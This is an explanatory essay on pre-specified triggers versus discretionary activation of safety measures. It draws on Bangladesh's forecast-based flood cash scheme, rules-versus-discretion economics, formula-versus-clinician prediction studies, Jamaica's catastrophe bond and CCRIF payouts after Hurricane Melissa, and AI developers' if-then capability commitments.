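# Pre-specified triggers versus discretionary activation of safety measures

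## What is a pre-specified trigger, and what does discretion mean here?

A pre-specified trigger is a rule, set in advance, that starts a specified action when a specified measurement crosses a specified level. Under discretionary activation, a person or body judges whether a case warrants the measure once the case arises. Relief agencies, insurers, bank supervisors and stock exchanges use both, often side by side, and since 2023 some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have written similar triggers into their safety policies.

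A flood in Bangladesh shows how a trigger works. On 11 July 2020 the country's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre predicted that the Jamuna river would soon rise more than 85 centimetres above the official danger level at Bahadurabad, a gauging station at the river's upstream end. The United Nations and its partners had written down that condition about two weeks earlier, so nobody had to meet and decide whether this flood deserved a response. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-relief agency, sent cash by mobile phone to poor households on the flood plain. According to WFP's *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable*, the first of it arrived four days before the severe flooding, 100 days earlier than in the agency's response to the 2019 flood.

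The ordinary route is slower. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how WFP and the government work out which areas flooded, look for money, check which households were hit and only then distribute cash, which often arrives two or three months after the flood. The government also gives relief of its own. On 12 July 2026 the Ministry of Disaster Management and Relief allocated 46 million taka and 8,950 tonnes of rice, the national news agency BSS reported in *Tk 4.60cr, 8,950 tonnes of rice allocated for flood, disaster relief* (2026). A ministry that meets to decide can consider things that gauges don't record, such as which roads are out or which district had help last month. But it may also delay relief to wait for more information, and people may sell their livestock in the meantime.

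Christian and colleagues tested the effect of delay in a randomised trial during the Jamuna flood of 2024. Some villages received 5,000 taka per household (about $41) two days before the peak, and others received the same sum about a month after it. In results pooled with a similar trial in Nepal, the share of households with an acceptable diet in the weeks after the flood was 4.2 percentage points higher in the early group. The gap closed once the later group had its money. This modest gain from speed is not evidence that a rule picks the right floods better than a ministry would, because the researchers fixed the recipients in advance in both groups and varied only the date.

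### The parts of a trigger

The UN's plan for the 2020 season, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), is a good specimen because every part is on paper.

The index is the quantity a trigger is based on. Here it was the water level that the Centre's computer model predicted at Bahadurabad up to five days ahead. In *Parametric Insurance for Disasters*, a primer on insurance that pays out on a measurement instead of an assessed loss, Sengupta and Kousky (2020) say such an index should be independent, objectively measurable straight after the disaster, and correlated with the actual losses. River height does well on the first two criteria. The third is harder to meet because a gauge doesn't show which houses stand on mounds. The chance that the index doesn't match the actual harm is called basis risk.

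The threshold is the value of the index at which the trigger fires. The planners set it at 0.85 metres above the danger level, which is 20.35 metres above the national datum. *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) reports that the water also had to stay there for three days.

Someone has to compute the index and declare when it has crossed the threshold. Insurers call this party the calculation agent and want it to be independent. In Bangladesh, the Centre ran the model, and a monitoring team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society logged the forecasts twice a day and announced a crossing by email and WhatsApp. The Red Crescent was also due to hand out cash to 6,000 of the households, so the party declaring a crossing was not entirely separate from the payout.

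The main action was a single payment of 4,500 taka (about $53) to each of 61,500 households. Other agencies planned to deliver animal feed, watertight storage drums and hygiene kits.

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund financed the scheme, having set aside $5.34 million and approved the agencies' projects before the season began. Committing the money early was important because a trigger with no money behind it only starts a round of fundraising. When the scheme was triggered again on 4 July 2024, Alhassan reports, the fund allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the flood alerts. Even with money set aside, bank transfers were too slow for a five-day warning in the 2020 plan, so the agencies arranged to advance their own cash.

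The last part is the rule for standing down. If the river had not triggered the full payout by 31 October 2020, the agencies would have had to return any unspent money. The fund guaranteed only one automatic payout during the two-year pilot, and payouts for any further flood would again be decided case by case.

The plan also had a weaker trigger that came before the main one. When a global flood model forecast, ten days ahead, a more than 50% chance of a flow above 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days, the agencies could start spending on preparation, such as checking that recipients' mobile accounts worked. This readiness trigger fired on 4 July 2020, eight days after the UN had approved the plan, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.

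### From hard trigger to pure discretion

Triggers differ in how much room they leave for a person to intervene between the measurement and the action. A hard trigger, such as a household fuse, leaves none. When the current passes a set level, the wire melts and breaks the circuit. Under a presumptive trigger, the action follows unless a named body overrides it and gives reasons. For example, a university might exclude any student whose average falls below a set mark unless the examination board votes to keep the student and records why. An advisory alert, such as a fuel warning light, comes on at a fixed level, but the driver decides whether to stop. Pure discretion involves no number, as when a referee looks at the fog and abandons the match.

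The Bangladesh plan is close to fully automatic. People read the forecast and sent the message, but the plan didn't assign anyone to judge whether a particular flood justified the spending. After the forecast crossed the threshold, the UN's Resident Coordinator, its most senior official in the country, could call a meeting to coordinate with the government. In a presumptive version of the plan, the fund would pay unless the Coordinator stopped it within six hours and published the reasons. The scheme also included an advisory alert. In 2024, according to ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024*, WFP sent cash to 89,560 households, while flood warnings went out to about two million people, who had to decide for themselves how to respond.

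Every pre-specified trigger involves discretion, because someone has to choose the threshold. The 85-centimetre trigger is an example. Hassan recounts that a survey team measured house heights in four localities in 2015 and asked residents when they leave. They leave when water covers the floor, at about one metre above the danger level. Based on 55 years of records, a flood reaches that height in roughly one year in ten. The five-day forecast was off by 15 to 30 centimetres on average, so the designers lowered the threshold by 15 centimetres, to 85. Other people could reasonably have chosen another gauge, or set the threshold at the level where wells and latrines flood, which happens earlier and makes people ill.

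The measurement also involved judgement. Forecasters at the Centre enter some upstream river data into the model by hand, based on expert opinion. In July 2020 the model forecast only five days ahead, so the monitoring team used three other forecasts to judge whether the water would stay high for the required three days.

People can also rewrite the rule or let it lapse. Four of the five floods between 2016 and 2020 passed the 85-centimetre mark, which the designers had meant for unusual events. The 2020 readiness trigger required a flow expected one year in five, but by 2025 it required a flow expected one year in ten, according to the presentation *From Inception to Impact* (2025). The Red Crescent's own flood protocol, which uses the same gauge, needed a formal extension request to cover the 2026 monsoon, according to the IFRC, the international Red Cross federation. So a trigger differs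 from discretionary activation mostly in when people exercise their judgement. The designers of a trigger do so before they know which flood is coming, whose district it will hit and what else the budget has to cover that month.

### Two ways to be wrong

A trigger can fail by not firing when harm occurs (a missed event) or by firing when no harm follows (a false alarm). Discretionary decisions can fail in the same two ways, but their failures are harder to count because nobody wrote down beforehand what should have prompted them.

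| | Severe flood follows | No severe flood follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | Correct activation: households have cash before the water comes | False alarm: the fund pays and the river stays low |
| **Trigger does not fire** | Missed event: households face the flood without the cash | Correct inaction: the money stays in the fund |

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Hassan gives the figures for Bahadurabad, with the average interval between floods of each height:

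| Water level | What the water reaches | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Danger level (19.5 m) | Fields | 2 years |
| Danger level + 0.5 m | House yards | 4 years |
| Danger level + 1.0 m | House floors | 10 years |
| Danger level + 1.5 m | Halfway up the walls | 50 years |
| Danger level + 2.0 m | The full height of the walls | 100 years |

A threshold at the danger level would trigger a payment every second year, mostly when only fields flooded. A threshold two metres higher would trigger one once in a century and miss floods that reach the windows of houses. The designers took 15 centimetres off the threshold, accepting more false alarms so that people would not miss a payment when a forecast ran slightly low. This allowance may have been too small. After the 2020 season, Hassan found that forecasts four and five days ahead tended to be 30 to 40 centimetres too low, which is enough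 to put a flood that covers house floors below the threshold. Lowering the threshold again would catch more of those floods but also trigger payments for more harmless ones, and only a better forecast can reduce both errors.

The three-day condition is another adjustable setting of this kind. On 29 June 2020, a first flood wave rose above the threshold and stayed there for 39 hours. The trigger did not activate because the forecast duration was less than 72 hours. Whether that counts as a missed event depends on how those 39 hours affected the people living there, which the gauge does not measure.

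Past records give a rough idea of how often a trigger errs. Hassan's team applied the two stages of the 2020 scheme to the years since 1987. The river reached the readiness level and then the activation level twice, only the readiness level three times, and only the activation level three times. As a predictor of the activation level, the readiness trigger therefore had two hits, three false alarms and three misses. Eight cases are very few, and they show how well one stage predicts the other, not how well either predicts suffering. Still, a readiness trigger with that record can be worth having, because a false alarm leads only to some phone calls and paperwork. The same record would be a poor basis for evacuating a city. Where to put the threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which depend on the action as much as on the river.

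A trigger can also fire for a real flood but too late, a problem the two-by-two table leaves out. During flash floods in the north-east in April 2026, the working group that monitors the triggers confirmed an activation on a day when, according to WFP, water had already covered the fields, too late to protect the crops.

### Triggers that pay and triggers that stop

Nearly everybody near the Jamuna wants the trigger to fire when the water is high, because households get cash and agencies get funds. The payer set the money aside before the season and already regards it as spent. Any incentive to distort the reading would favour firing too easily, and even a false alarm gives money to poor families.

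Suppose the same reading closed the river to commercial ferries. The ferry owners would lose income on every day above the threshold, and would get nothing in return when the alarm was false. They would have reason to dispute the gauge, lobby for a higher threshold and ask for an exemption in the busy season. Because they know the river best, some of their objections would be right, and an official would struggle to tell which. A trigger that stops a profitable activity gives the people bound by it a reason to resist, and that reason is strongest when the trigger is about to fire. Setting money aside beforehand would remove that reason only if the money were used to compensate the owners.

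Most triggers for AI are of the stopping kind. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Several have promised that if a model reaches a stated ability, they will have stated safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development if the safeguards are not ready. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls such a promise an if-then commitment, and the level of ability that triggers it a capability threshold. The measure of ability is less settled than a river level. Most tests pose easier tasks than the one people fear, and the primer suggests acting when results show that a model is near the threshold, much as the flood planners took 15 centimetres off their metre. It also warns against expecting voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and describes escape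 clauses that would release a developer if a rival outside the arrangement came close to building a more capable model. At that time there was little outside oversight of these policies, so the companies that had the most to lose if a model crossed a threshold were also the ones judging whether it had.

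## When does committing in advance beat deciding case by case?

When a developer promises to delay a dangerous model, the delay is still hypothetical. By the time a test result triggers it, customers may be waiting, which makes the delay costly. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is best when the planner makes it, but the planner no longer prefers it when the time comes to act. Time inconsistency is the main argument for fixing a decision in advance, and the main argument against is that whoever decides later knows more.

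### Why well-meaning planners go back on good plans

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem can arise even when policymakers are competent, agree on their aims and understand the effects of their actions. In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once houses are there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build unless a law forbids it, and the army's engineers then put up the levees.

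Suppose, using invented numbers, that living on the plain is worth 20 to the households, that a flood would do damage of 80, and that a levee costing 50 would prevent it. If the government can bind itself never to build the levee, households compare 20 with 80 and stay away, and nobody gains or loses. If it can't, households move in because they expect the government to compare 50 with 80 once the houses are up, and build. The households are then 20 better off and the taxpayers 50 worse off, so society has lost 30, although each choice was sensible.

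Kydland and Prescott worked out when committing in advance beats deciding case by case. People can anticipate a later policy and change what they do earlier. A government that waits to decide takes those earlier choices as given, so it leaves out a term that a forward-looking planner would count, which is the policy's effect on earlier choices multiplied by the effect of those choices on welfare. Deciding late gives the best result only if one of those two effects is zero.

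Their main application was inflation. In their model, u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*, where u is unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation that people expect, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. A policymaker can push unemployment below u* only by producing more inflation than people expect. Doing so looks worthwhile in every period, so people come to expect the extra inflation, and the country ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment than with stable prices.

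As a remedy, they proposed rules that are simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker breaks them, and slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Such rules can still take circumstances into account. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a flat rule, such as never giving flood relief, from a rule that sets out in advance a different response for each situation, as a trigger does.

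This argument gives little support to the cash trigger on the Jamuna. The fund's payment policy doesn't affect the river, and the prospect of about $53 is unlikely to draw many families onto the flood plain. The argument is stronger when a safety measure restrains somebody who can plan around an official's leniency, such as a bank that takes more risk because it expects a rescue. Officials may also be reluctant to act because doing so is unpleasant or has consequences they want to avoid. Kydland and Prescott's policymakers don't have this reluctance, and adding it strengthens the case for commitment.

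### What a rule costs to write and to apply

Deciding in advance can also save work. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 80 kilometres an hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules usually take more work to write because somebody has to find out what the right speed is, but standards take more work to apply because every driver has to guess what is reasonable and every court has to work it out again.

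Rules save labour when the same situation comes up often. Suppose that designing a trigger takes 500 hours and applying it takes 5 hours per event, while deciding each case from scratch takes 55. The trigger saves 50 hours per event, so it makes up for the design time after ten events. The Jamuna floods often enough to justify measuring house heights and going through 55 years of river records. A trigger for a danger that can arise only once would never save enough labour to make up for that effort, so the case for it would have to rest on time inconsistency or speed.

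Kaplow's analysis also favors rules because people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer that knows the threshold a year ahead can have its safeguards ready, while one that expects an official to decide later has to guess what will satisfy the official.

Much of the bad fit that people complain about in rules comes from keeping them simple rather than from writing them in advance. A single speed limit penalizes a careful driver on an empty road and permits a reckless one in fog, but lawmakers could write a lower limit for fog into the rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is set. Designers can therefore improve the fit by adding conditions, as the Bangladesh planners did when they required high water for three days, though they can add only the conditions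 they have thought of.

### What the authors of a rule cannot know

Discretion is useful when something happens that the plan didn't anticipate. Halac and Yared, who study limits on government borrowing, point out that a fiscal constitution cannot specify what to do in every contingency, so some discretion may be best. The same holds for a flood plan. If an embankment fails far from the river gauge, families can lose their homes while the index stays below the threshold. Under the trigger alone, they get nothing until somebody rewrites the plan, whereas an official with discretion can send money the day they hear about the flood.

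Information also arrives after a plan is signed, but the 2020 plan allowed only forecasts to be used. When the first flood wave fell short of the required three days, somebody in the villages could have found out whether families had lost their food stores, but under the plan that report could not have affected the decision.

People may also set a threshold without knowing enough to set it well. Hassan found that the designers at Bahadurabad, despite having decades of records, underestimated how low the forecasts tended to run. An official can correct for such a bias as soon as somebody notices it, while a trigger stays wrong until its owners revise it. A new kind of danger may have no records at all. Waiting then has some value, because a government that keeps its discretion this year can still adopt a rule next year, when it knows more, but a bad rule is harder to withdraw once everybody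 has organised around it.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers who don't understand the economy should stick to passive rules, such as constant growth in the money supply. In one of their simulated economies, every attempt to fine-tune investment provoked a larger change in how firms behaved, and economic fluctuations grew. Their reasoning applies poorly to safety measures because it depends on inaction being fairly safe. When a town may need to be evacuated, for example, doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice.

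### How much freedom to leave

A planner can make a commitment that is breakable, but with a penalty large enough to deter breaking it in ordinary times. Lohmann, a political economist, holds that a well-designed institution combines credibility with flexibility, and her 1992 model of a central bank favours this kind of commitment. In the model, a government prone to the inflation problem appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds less to output shocks than the government would like. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does so. After an ordinary shock, dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker carries on. After an extreme shock, it would be, so the banker gives way to avoid dismissal.

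The result then depends on the penalty for breaking the commitment. With no penalty, the government has full discretion, and with an infinite one, it has a rule without exceptions. Lohmann argues in a later article that the penalty comes from an audience that would punish a breach, and that some breaches go unnoticed or bother nobody. A government can therefore break a promise with little penalty if outsiders can't check it. Escape clauses can also do harm when a government already has little credibility. If people expect it to use the clause, a country that is free to adjust its exchange rate under stress may end up worse off than one that has fixed the rate permanently.

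Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied how much choice a tempted decision-maker should keep. In their model, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now, c, and saving, k. Beforehand, she values the outcome at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the benefits of spending and saving, and θ is how badly she will need to spend when the time comes, which she doesn't know yet. When the time comes, she values it at θU(c) + βW(k), with β no greater than 1. The smaller β is, the more she is tempted to overspend. Only she can observe θ, so when she asks for more money, nobody else can tell whether she needs it or is tempted.

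The best commitment in this model always includes a minimum level of saving. If the possible needs follow a certain kind of distribution, which the paper specifies, the best commitment is that minimum with complete freedom above it. Freedom below the minimum has no value because people who report the most extreme need would use it to spend more than their earlier selves would have wanted under any circumstances. When there are only two levels of need, the person should keep some choice if temptation is mild compared with the gap between the levels, and have none if it is strong. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can sometimes involve destroying some of the money, even with only two levels of need.

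For a safety measure, the equivalent of minimum saving is a set of safeguards that the official can add to but not waive. In the model, if an outsider could verify the person's need, commitment and flexibility would no longer conflict, because she could write down in advance how much to spend at each level of need. A trigger likewise sets out in advance what to do at each level of an index. If the index captured everything relevant, there would be no reason to allow discretion, so discretion is worth keeping only for what the index leaves out.

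### Do people use their extra information well?

The value of that remainder depends on how people use it. Psychologists have studied this by having a professional and a formula predict the same outcome for the same people. In an early comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess scored 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons by how many of 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and that they left many cases undecided.

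In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by a formula with predictions made by professionals. He counted one as a win for the professionals, but later critics corrected its statistics. With that correction, the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study.

The largest test is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000). They gathered 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons, that predicted health outcomes or human behaviour, from diagnoses to bankruptcies. They accepted a study only if the professional had at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies the professional had more. They took the median difference within each study and counted it as decisive only if it was about as large as the difference between 60% and 50% accuracy.

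| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Professional clearly better | 8 |

On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the professionals. The eight studies that favoured the professionals had nothing obvious in common, and neither experience nor training made much difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall.

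This is strong evidence against assuming that an official who knows more will predict better, but it is weaker evidence for triggers. The best results came from formulas that weighted several variables, while a trigger often depends on only one. The researchers could also check every prediction against what later happened, which nobody can do for a danger that has not yet occurred. The formulas still used human judgement. A 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy combined 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions. People in that study supplied good information but were poor at combining it. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatric staff.

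Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. Each such fact is too rare for anyone to build into a formula, but there are many kinds, and together they might affect a good share of cases.

Grove and Meehl reply that the professional and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so professionals who were usually right to overrule the formula would beat it overall. The studies show that they don't. People remember the mistakes that overruling would have prevented and forget the ones it caused.

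The reply counts against overruling formulas in general but is less decisive about true broken-leg cases. Grove and Meehl concede that professionals often disagree with a formula only because they weigh the same facts inconsistently, and that those errors could hide a smaller number of justified exceptions. They knew of no study that separated the two. They advise overruling a formula only when the evidence is very clear. The hip cast meets that standard because anyone can see it and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans, but an official's feeling that this flood is different would not meet it.

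### A break-even calculation

An official who predicts danger better than a trigger does still has to act on the prediction. An invented example shows how much that matters. Danger is present on one occasion in ten. A missed event causes 100 units of loss, a false alarm causes 5, and acting in time against a real danger causes none.

In a hypothetical case, 10% of occasions are dangerous, a missed danger causes a loss of 100, and a false alarm causes a loss of 5. A trigger that catches 80% of dangers and gives a false alarm on 10% of safe occasions has an expected loss per occasion of 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.45. An official sees 95% of dangers and has false alarms on 5% of safe occasions. If he always acts on what he sees, his expected loss is 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725, less than a third of the trigger's.

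Suppose the official would suffer personally for acting, so he acts on a warning only with probability q. If he never acts, the expected loss is 10. Each increase in q removes some missed events and adds a few false alarms, so the expected loss is 10 − 9.275q. This equals the trigger's 2.45 when q is about 0.81. An official who detects danger much more accurately than the trigger still does worse than it if he fails to act on more than about one warning in five.

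That figure depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Trigger's loss | Official's loss | Trigger wins if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.45 | 10 − 9.275q | 0.81 |
| Trigger catches only 60% of dangers | 4.45 | 10 − 9.275q | 0.60 |
| A false alarm costs 50 | 6.50 | 10 − 7.25q | 0.48 |
| People carry out the trigger 9 times in 10 | 3.21 | 10 − 9.275q | 0.73 |

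Delay has much the same effect as reluctance. A trigger that activates on time is better than an official who always acts but does so only after more than about 18% of the preventable harm has happened.

Discretion becomes more attractive when the index is poor or false alarms are expensive, which matters for triggers that stop a profitable activity. If a false alarm costs 50, the trigger does better than discretion only if the official ignores more than half of his own warnings.

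The more often an event recurs, the sooner a trigger's savings exceed the cost of designing it. If that cost is 10 and the official acts 70% of the time, the trigger saves about 1.06 per occasion, and its total savings exceed the design cost by the tenth. If the official acts only 30% of the time, they exceed it by the third, so a trigger can be justified even for a rare event when the official is very reluctant to act. But rare events also give designers few chances to learn how often the trigger errs, so the 80% and 10% in the example would be guesses.

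The last row of the table concerns enforcement. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, modelled a central bank that makes the best plan it can and then breaks it with a fixed probability, with full commitment and pure discretion as the two extremes. Similarly, if people carry out the trigger with probability h, its expected loss is 10 − 7.55h, and it beats the official only when q is less than about 0.81h. To outweigh the official's better information, a trigger therefore has to make action considerably more likely than it would otherwise be. Setting money aside before the flood season does that. If a developer computes its own index, declares its own crossings and can amend its own policy, h may be hardly higher than q, even without competition from rivals.

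## How do index triggers release money after or before a disaster?

Disaster insurers deal with the enforcement problem by dividing the work among three organisations. One measures the storm, another calculates the payout due under the contract, and a third already holds the money. None of them has to decide whether the victims deserve help. Two arrangements of this kind paid out after Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, and the amounts and most of the dates are public.

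### From the storm to the payment

Jamaica's largest single cover was a contract with the World Bank for up to $150 million. Its index was a hurricane's central pressure in millibars (mb), which falls as a storm gets stronger. Aircraft flew into Hurricane Melissa to measure it. The US National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) put the pressure at 892 mb when the storm came ashore in south-west Jamaica, with winds of 185 miles an hour.

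The Center was also the reporting agency, the body whose figures both sides had agreed to accept. The contract relied on the track file that the Center compiles during a storm. According to *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, from the insurance news site Artemis, some older contracts used a reviewed version that could take weeks to appear and sometimes changed the numbers. Jamaica's contract skipped that review to get the figures sooner.

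The calculation agent, a risk-modelling firm called AIR Worldwide, was responsible for comparing the storm's track and pressure with a grid of 19 boxes covering Jamaica and the surrounding sea, each with its own threshold. Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica. Cat bond, parametrics can provide valuable recovery finance* gives thresholds of 920 mb for the outer boxes and 940 or 960 mb for those closer to shore. A storm that stays out at sea therefore has to be stronger to trigger a payment, which is a crude way of accounting for the damage it is likely to do.

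The payout ran on a sliding scale from 30% to 100% of the $150 million. Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa estimated single-digit billion insured loss. Cat bond payout likely* quotes the broker Aon, which helped to structure the deal, as saying that a hurricane over or near Jamaica would trigger the full payout if its pressure was 900 mb or lower. Melissa's pressure was 8 mb below that level.

AIR Worldwide confirmed the full payout nine days after Hurricane Melissa made landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), and the World Bank (2025) announced it on 7 November. Jamaica had the money by December, according to *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* (You), which also notes that the same contract paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024. Much of the wait for the Melissa money therefore came after the payout was confirmed.

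### The payout formula

A simple index policy pays on a straight line between two levels:

payout = limit × min(1, max(0, (I − a) / (e − a)))

Here I is the index, a is the level at which payment starts, and e is the level at which it reaches the limit, the most the policy can pay. The fraction gives the index's position between a and e. Taking the maximum with 0 stops the payout from going negative when the index is below a, and taking the minimum with 1 stops it from exceeding the limit.

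Suppose a government buys $20 million of cover that starts paying at a wind speed of 110 km/h and pays in full at 150 km/h. If a storm reaches 130 km/h, the policy pays (130 − 110) / (150 − 110) = 0.5 of the cover, or $10 million.

| Wind speed | Fraction of the limit | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 0 | $0 |
| 110 km/h | 0 | $0 |
| 120 km/h | 0.25 | $5 million |
| 130 km/h | 0.5 | $10 million |
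| 150 km/h | 1 | $20 million |
| 180 km/h | 1 | $20 million |

Some policies pay in steps instead. Sengupta and Kousky give the example of a policy that pays 50% of the limit for a category 3 hurricane, 75% for category 4 and 100% for category 5. Steps are easier to explain, but a small measurement error can change the payout much more. With a $20 million limit, an error of 1 km/h at the border between two categories would change the payout by $5 million, compared with at most $500,000 under the sloping policy above.

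The formula also works for an index that falls as the danger rises, such as central pressure, because a is then larger than e and the numerator and denominator are both negative. Jamaica's contract combined a slope with a step, since the smallest payout was 30%. Suppose the scale ran straight from 30% at 960 mb to 100% at 900 mb. A storm of 930 mb would then pay 65%, or $97.5 million. A storm of 961 mb would pay nothing, while one of 960 mb would pay $45 million, so disputes over a borderline storm would mostly be about a single millibar.

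### Paying on the storm, on a model or on the damage

A contract that pays on a physical measurement, as the World Bank's did, has a pure parametric trigger. With a modelled-loss trigger, the calculation agent feeds the measurements into a computer model that includes the country's buildings and other assets, and the contract pays according to the loss the model estimates. Ordinary home insurance is indemnity insurance, which pays according to the loss an assessor finds after inspecting the damage.

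Jamaica also had cover from CCRIF, an insurer that Caribbean and Central American governments use as a shared pool. Its cyclone policy pays on modelled losses from wind and storm surge. On 31 October, three days after landfall, CCRIF (2025) announced a payout of $70.8 million under this policy, the largest in its history. It advanced $8 million on 3 November, with the rest due by the 13th. On 6 November, CCRIF (2025) announced another $21.1 million from a separate policy based on the volume and distribution of rainfall. It explained that rainfall takes a few days longer to assess because it varies so much from place to place.

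| | Pure parametric | Modelled loss | Indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays on** | A physical measurement | A model's estimate of the loss | The loss an assessor finds |
| **Example** | The World Bank's contract with Jamaica | CCRIF's cyclone policy | Home insurance |
| **Time to pay** | Can be under two weeks | Can be under two weeks | Several weeks or months |
| **What can go wrong** | The storm and the damage don't match | The model or its list of assets is wrong | Delay and disputes over the claim |

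The payment times come from the Financial Protection Forum's factsheet *Parametric Insurance For Disaster Response*. The World Bank contract shows that these times are not guaranteed.

A pure parametric trigger is the easiest for outsiders to check. On the morning of 28 October, before Melissa reached land, Artemis could tell its readers that a pressure below 900 mb inside one of the boxes would mean a full payout, subject to the official calculation. Nobody could have worked this out for the cyclone policy without CCRIF's model. With a model, however, the payout can differ between a storm that hits a city and an equally strong one that hits empty hills, while with the grid it can differ only as far as the designers anticipated this when they chose the boxes.

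Indemnity insurance payouts match actual losses most closely, but only insured people receive them. Aon cited an industry campaign that said only 20% of Jamaican homes were insured, and about 95% of those were underinsured. In 2024, about 1,100 of the country's roughly 180,000 registered farmers had crop insurance. The government was the likelier source of help for people without insurance, and it can't wait for assessors to measure losses before it feeds and houses people.

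The Forum's factsheet also says that neither the buyer nor the seller of cover should be able to influence the index, its calculation or its reporting. Melissa's pressure met that test well because the Hurricane Center publishes it for everybody in the storm's path and would have published the same number if Jamaica had bought no insurance.

### Where the money waits

Jamaica could rely on the World Bank's promise partly because investors had handed over the $150 million in advance by buying a catastrophe bond. This works like an ordinary bond unless a specified disaster happens. The World Bank issues the bond and signs a contract with Jamaica on matching terms. Jamaica pays a premium, and the investors earn interest that includes a margin for the risk. If a storm triggers a payout, the investors lose that much of their money and Jamaica receives it. Otherwise, the investors get their money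 back when the bond matures.

This protection is expensive. The 2024 bond paid investors a risk margin of 7% a year, while the modellers expected average losses of 1.5% a year, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*. If Jamaica's premium matched the margin, the country paid $10.5 million a year for cover expected to pay out an average of $2.25 million a year. That is a poor bargain on average, but a government most needs the money in a year when a disaster cuts tax revenue and destroys roads.

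In May 2026, after Hurricane Melissa, the World Bank (2026) sold a $200 million replacement bond covering four hurricane seasons. The margin fell slightly, to 6.75%, although investors had just lost their entire investment in the previous bond.

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $150 million | $200 million |
| Yearly chance of any payout | 2.34% (about one year in 43) | 3.86% (about one year in 26) |
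| Expected loss per year | 1.5% | 2.48% |
| Risk margin per year | 7% | 6.75% |
| Number of investors | 15 | 25 |

On these figures, the new trigger is more likely to fire, and Jamaica pays less for each dollar of expected payout. Some of the difference may come only from the change of model, because Moody's RMS replaced AIR Worldwide as both risk modeller and calculation agent. Two competent firms can produce different estimates of the chance of a hurricane this strong.

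CCRIF spreads the risk among governments. If ten islands each have a 5% chance a year of needing $100 million, keeping a full reserve on each island ties up $1 billion. If disasters strike the islands independently, a shared reserve of $300 million covers every claim in about 999 years out of 1,000, because four or more islands almost never need the money in the same year. A real pool needs more, because one hurricane can hit several islands. Africa, the Pacific and Southeast Asia have similar pools. CCRIF had made 82 payouts totaling $483 million by November 2025, including both for Melissa.

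Jamaica arranges these sources in layers. Budget reserves and pre-agreed credit cover small, frequent losses, CCRIF covers larger ones, and the catastrophe bond covers rare, very large ones. After Melissa, the bond and CCRIF together paid $241.9 million. The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) gives the Hurricane Center's final figures for Jamaica as 45 deaths and $8.8 billion in losses, so the index payments covered a little under 3% of the losses. The payments gave Jamaica time, but it still depended on discretionary loans, aid and project funds for rebuilding, including a further package from the World Bank.

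### Paying on a forecast

Insurance pays out after a disaster, too late to prevent losses such as drowned livestock. Since floods and cyclones can often be forecast days ahead, relief agencies have started to use the forecast itself as the index that releases money. The Red Cross calls this forecast-based financing, and OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, calls it anticipatory action. The scheme on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh is one of the best-studied examples.

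Paying on a forecast means paying for some floods that never come, but it gives people time to move their animals, buy food before prices rise and get their families out.

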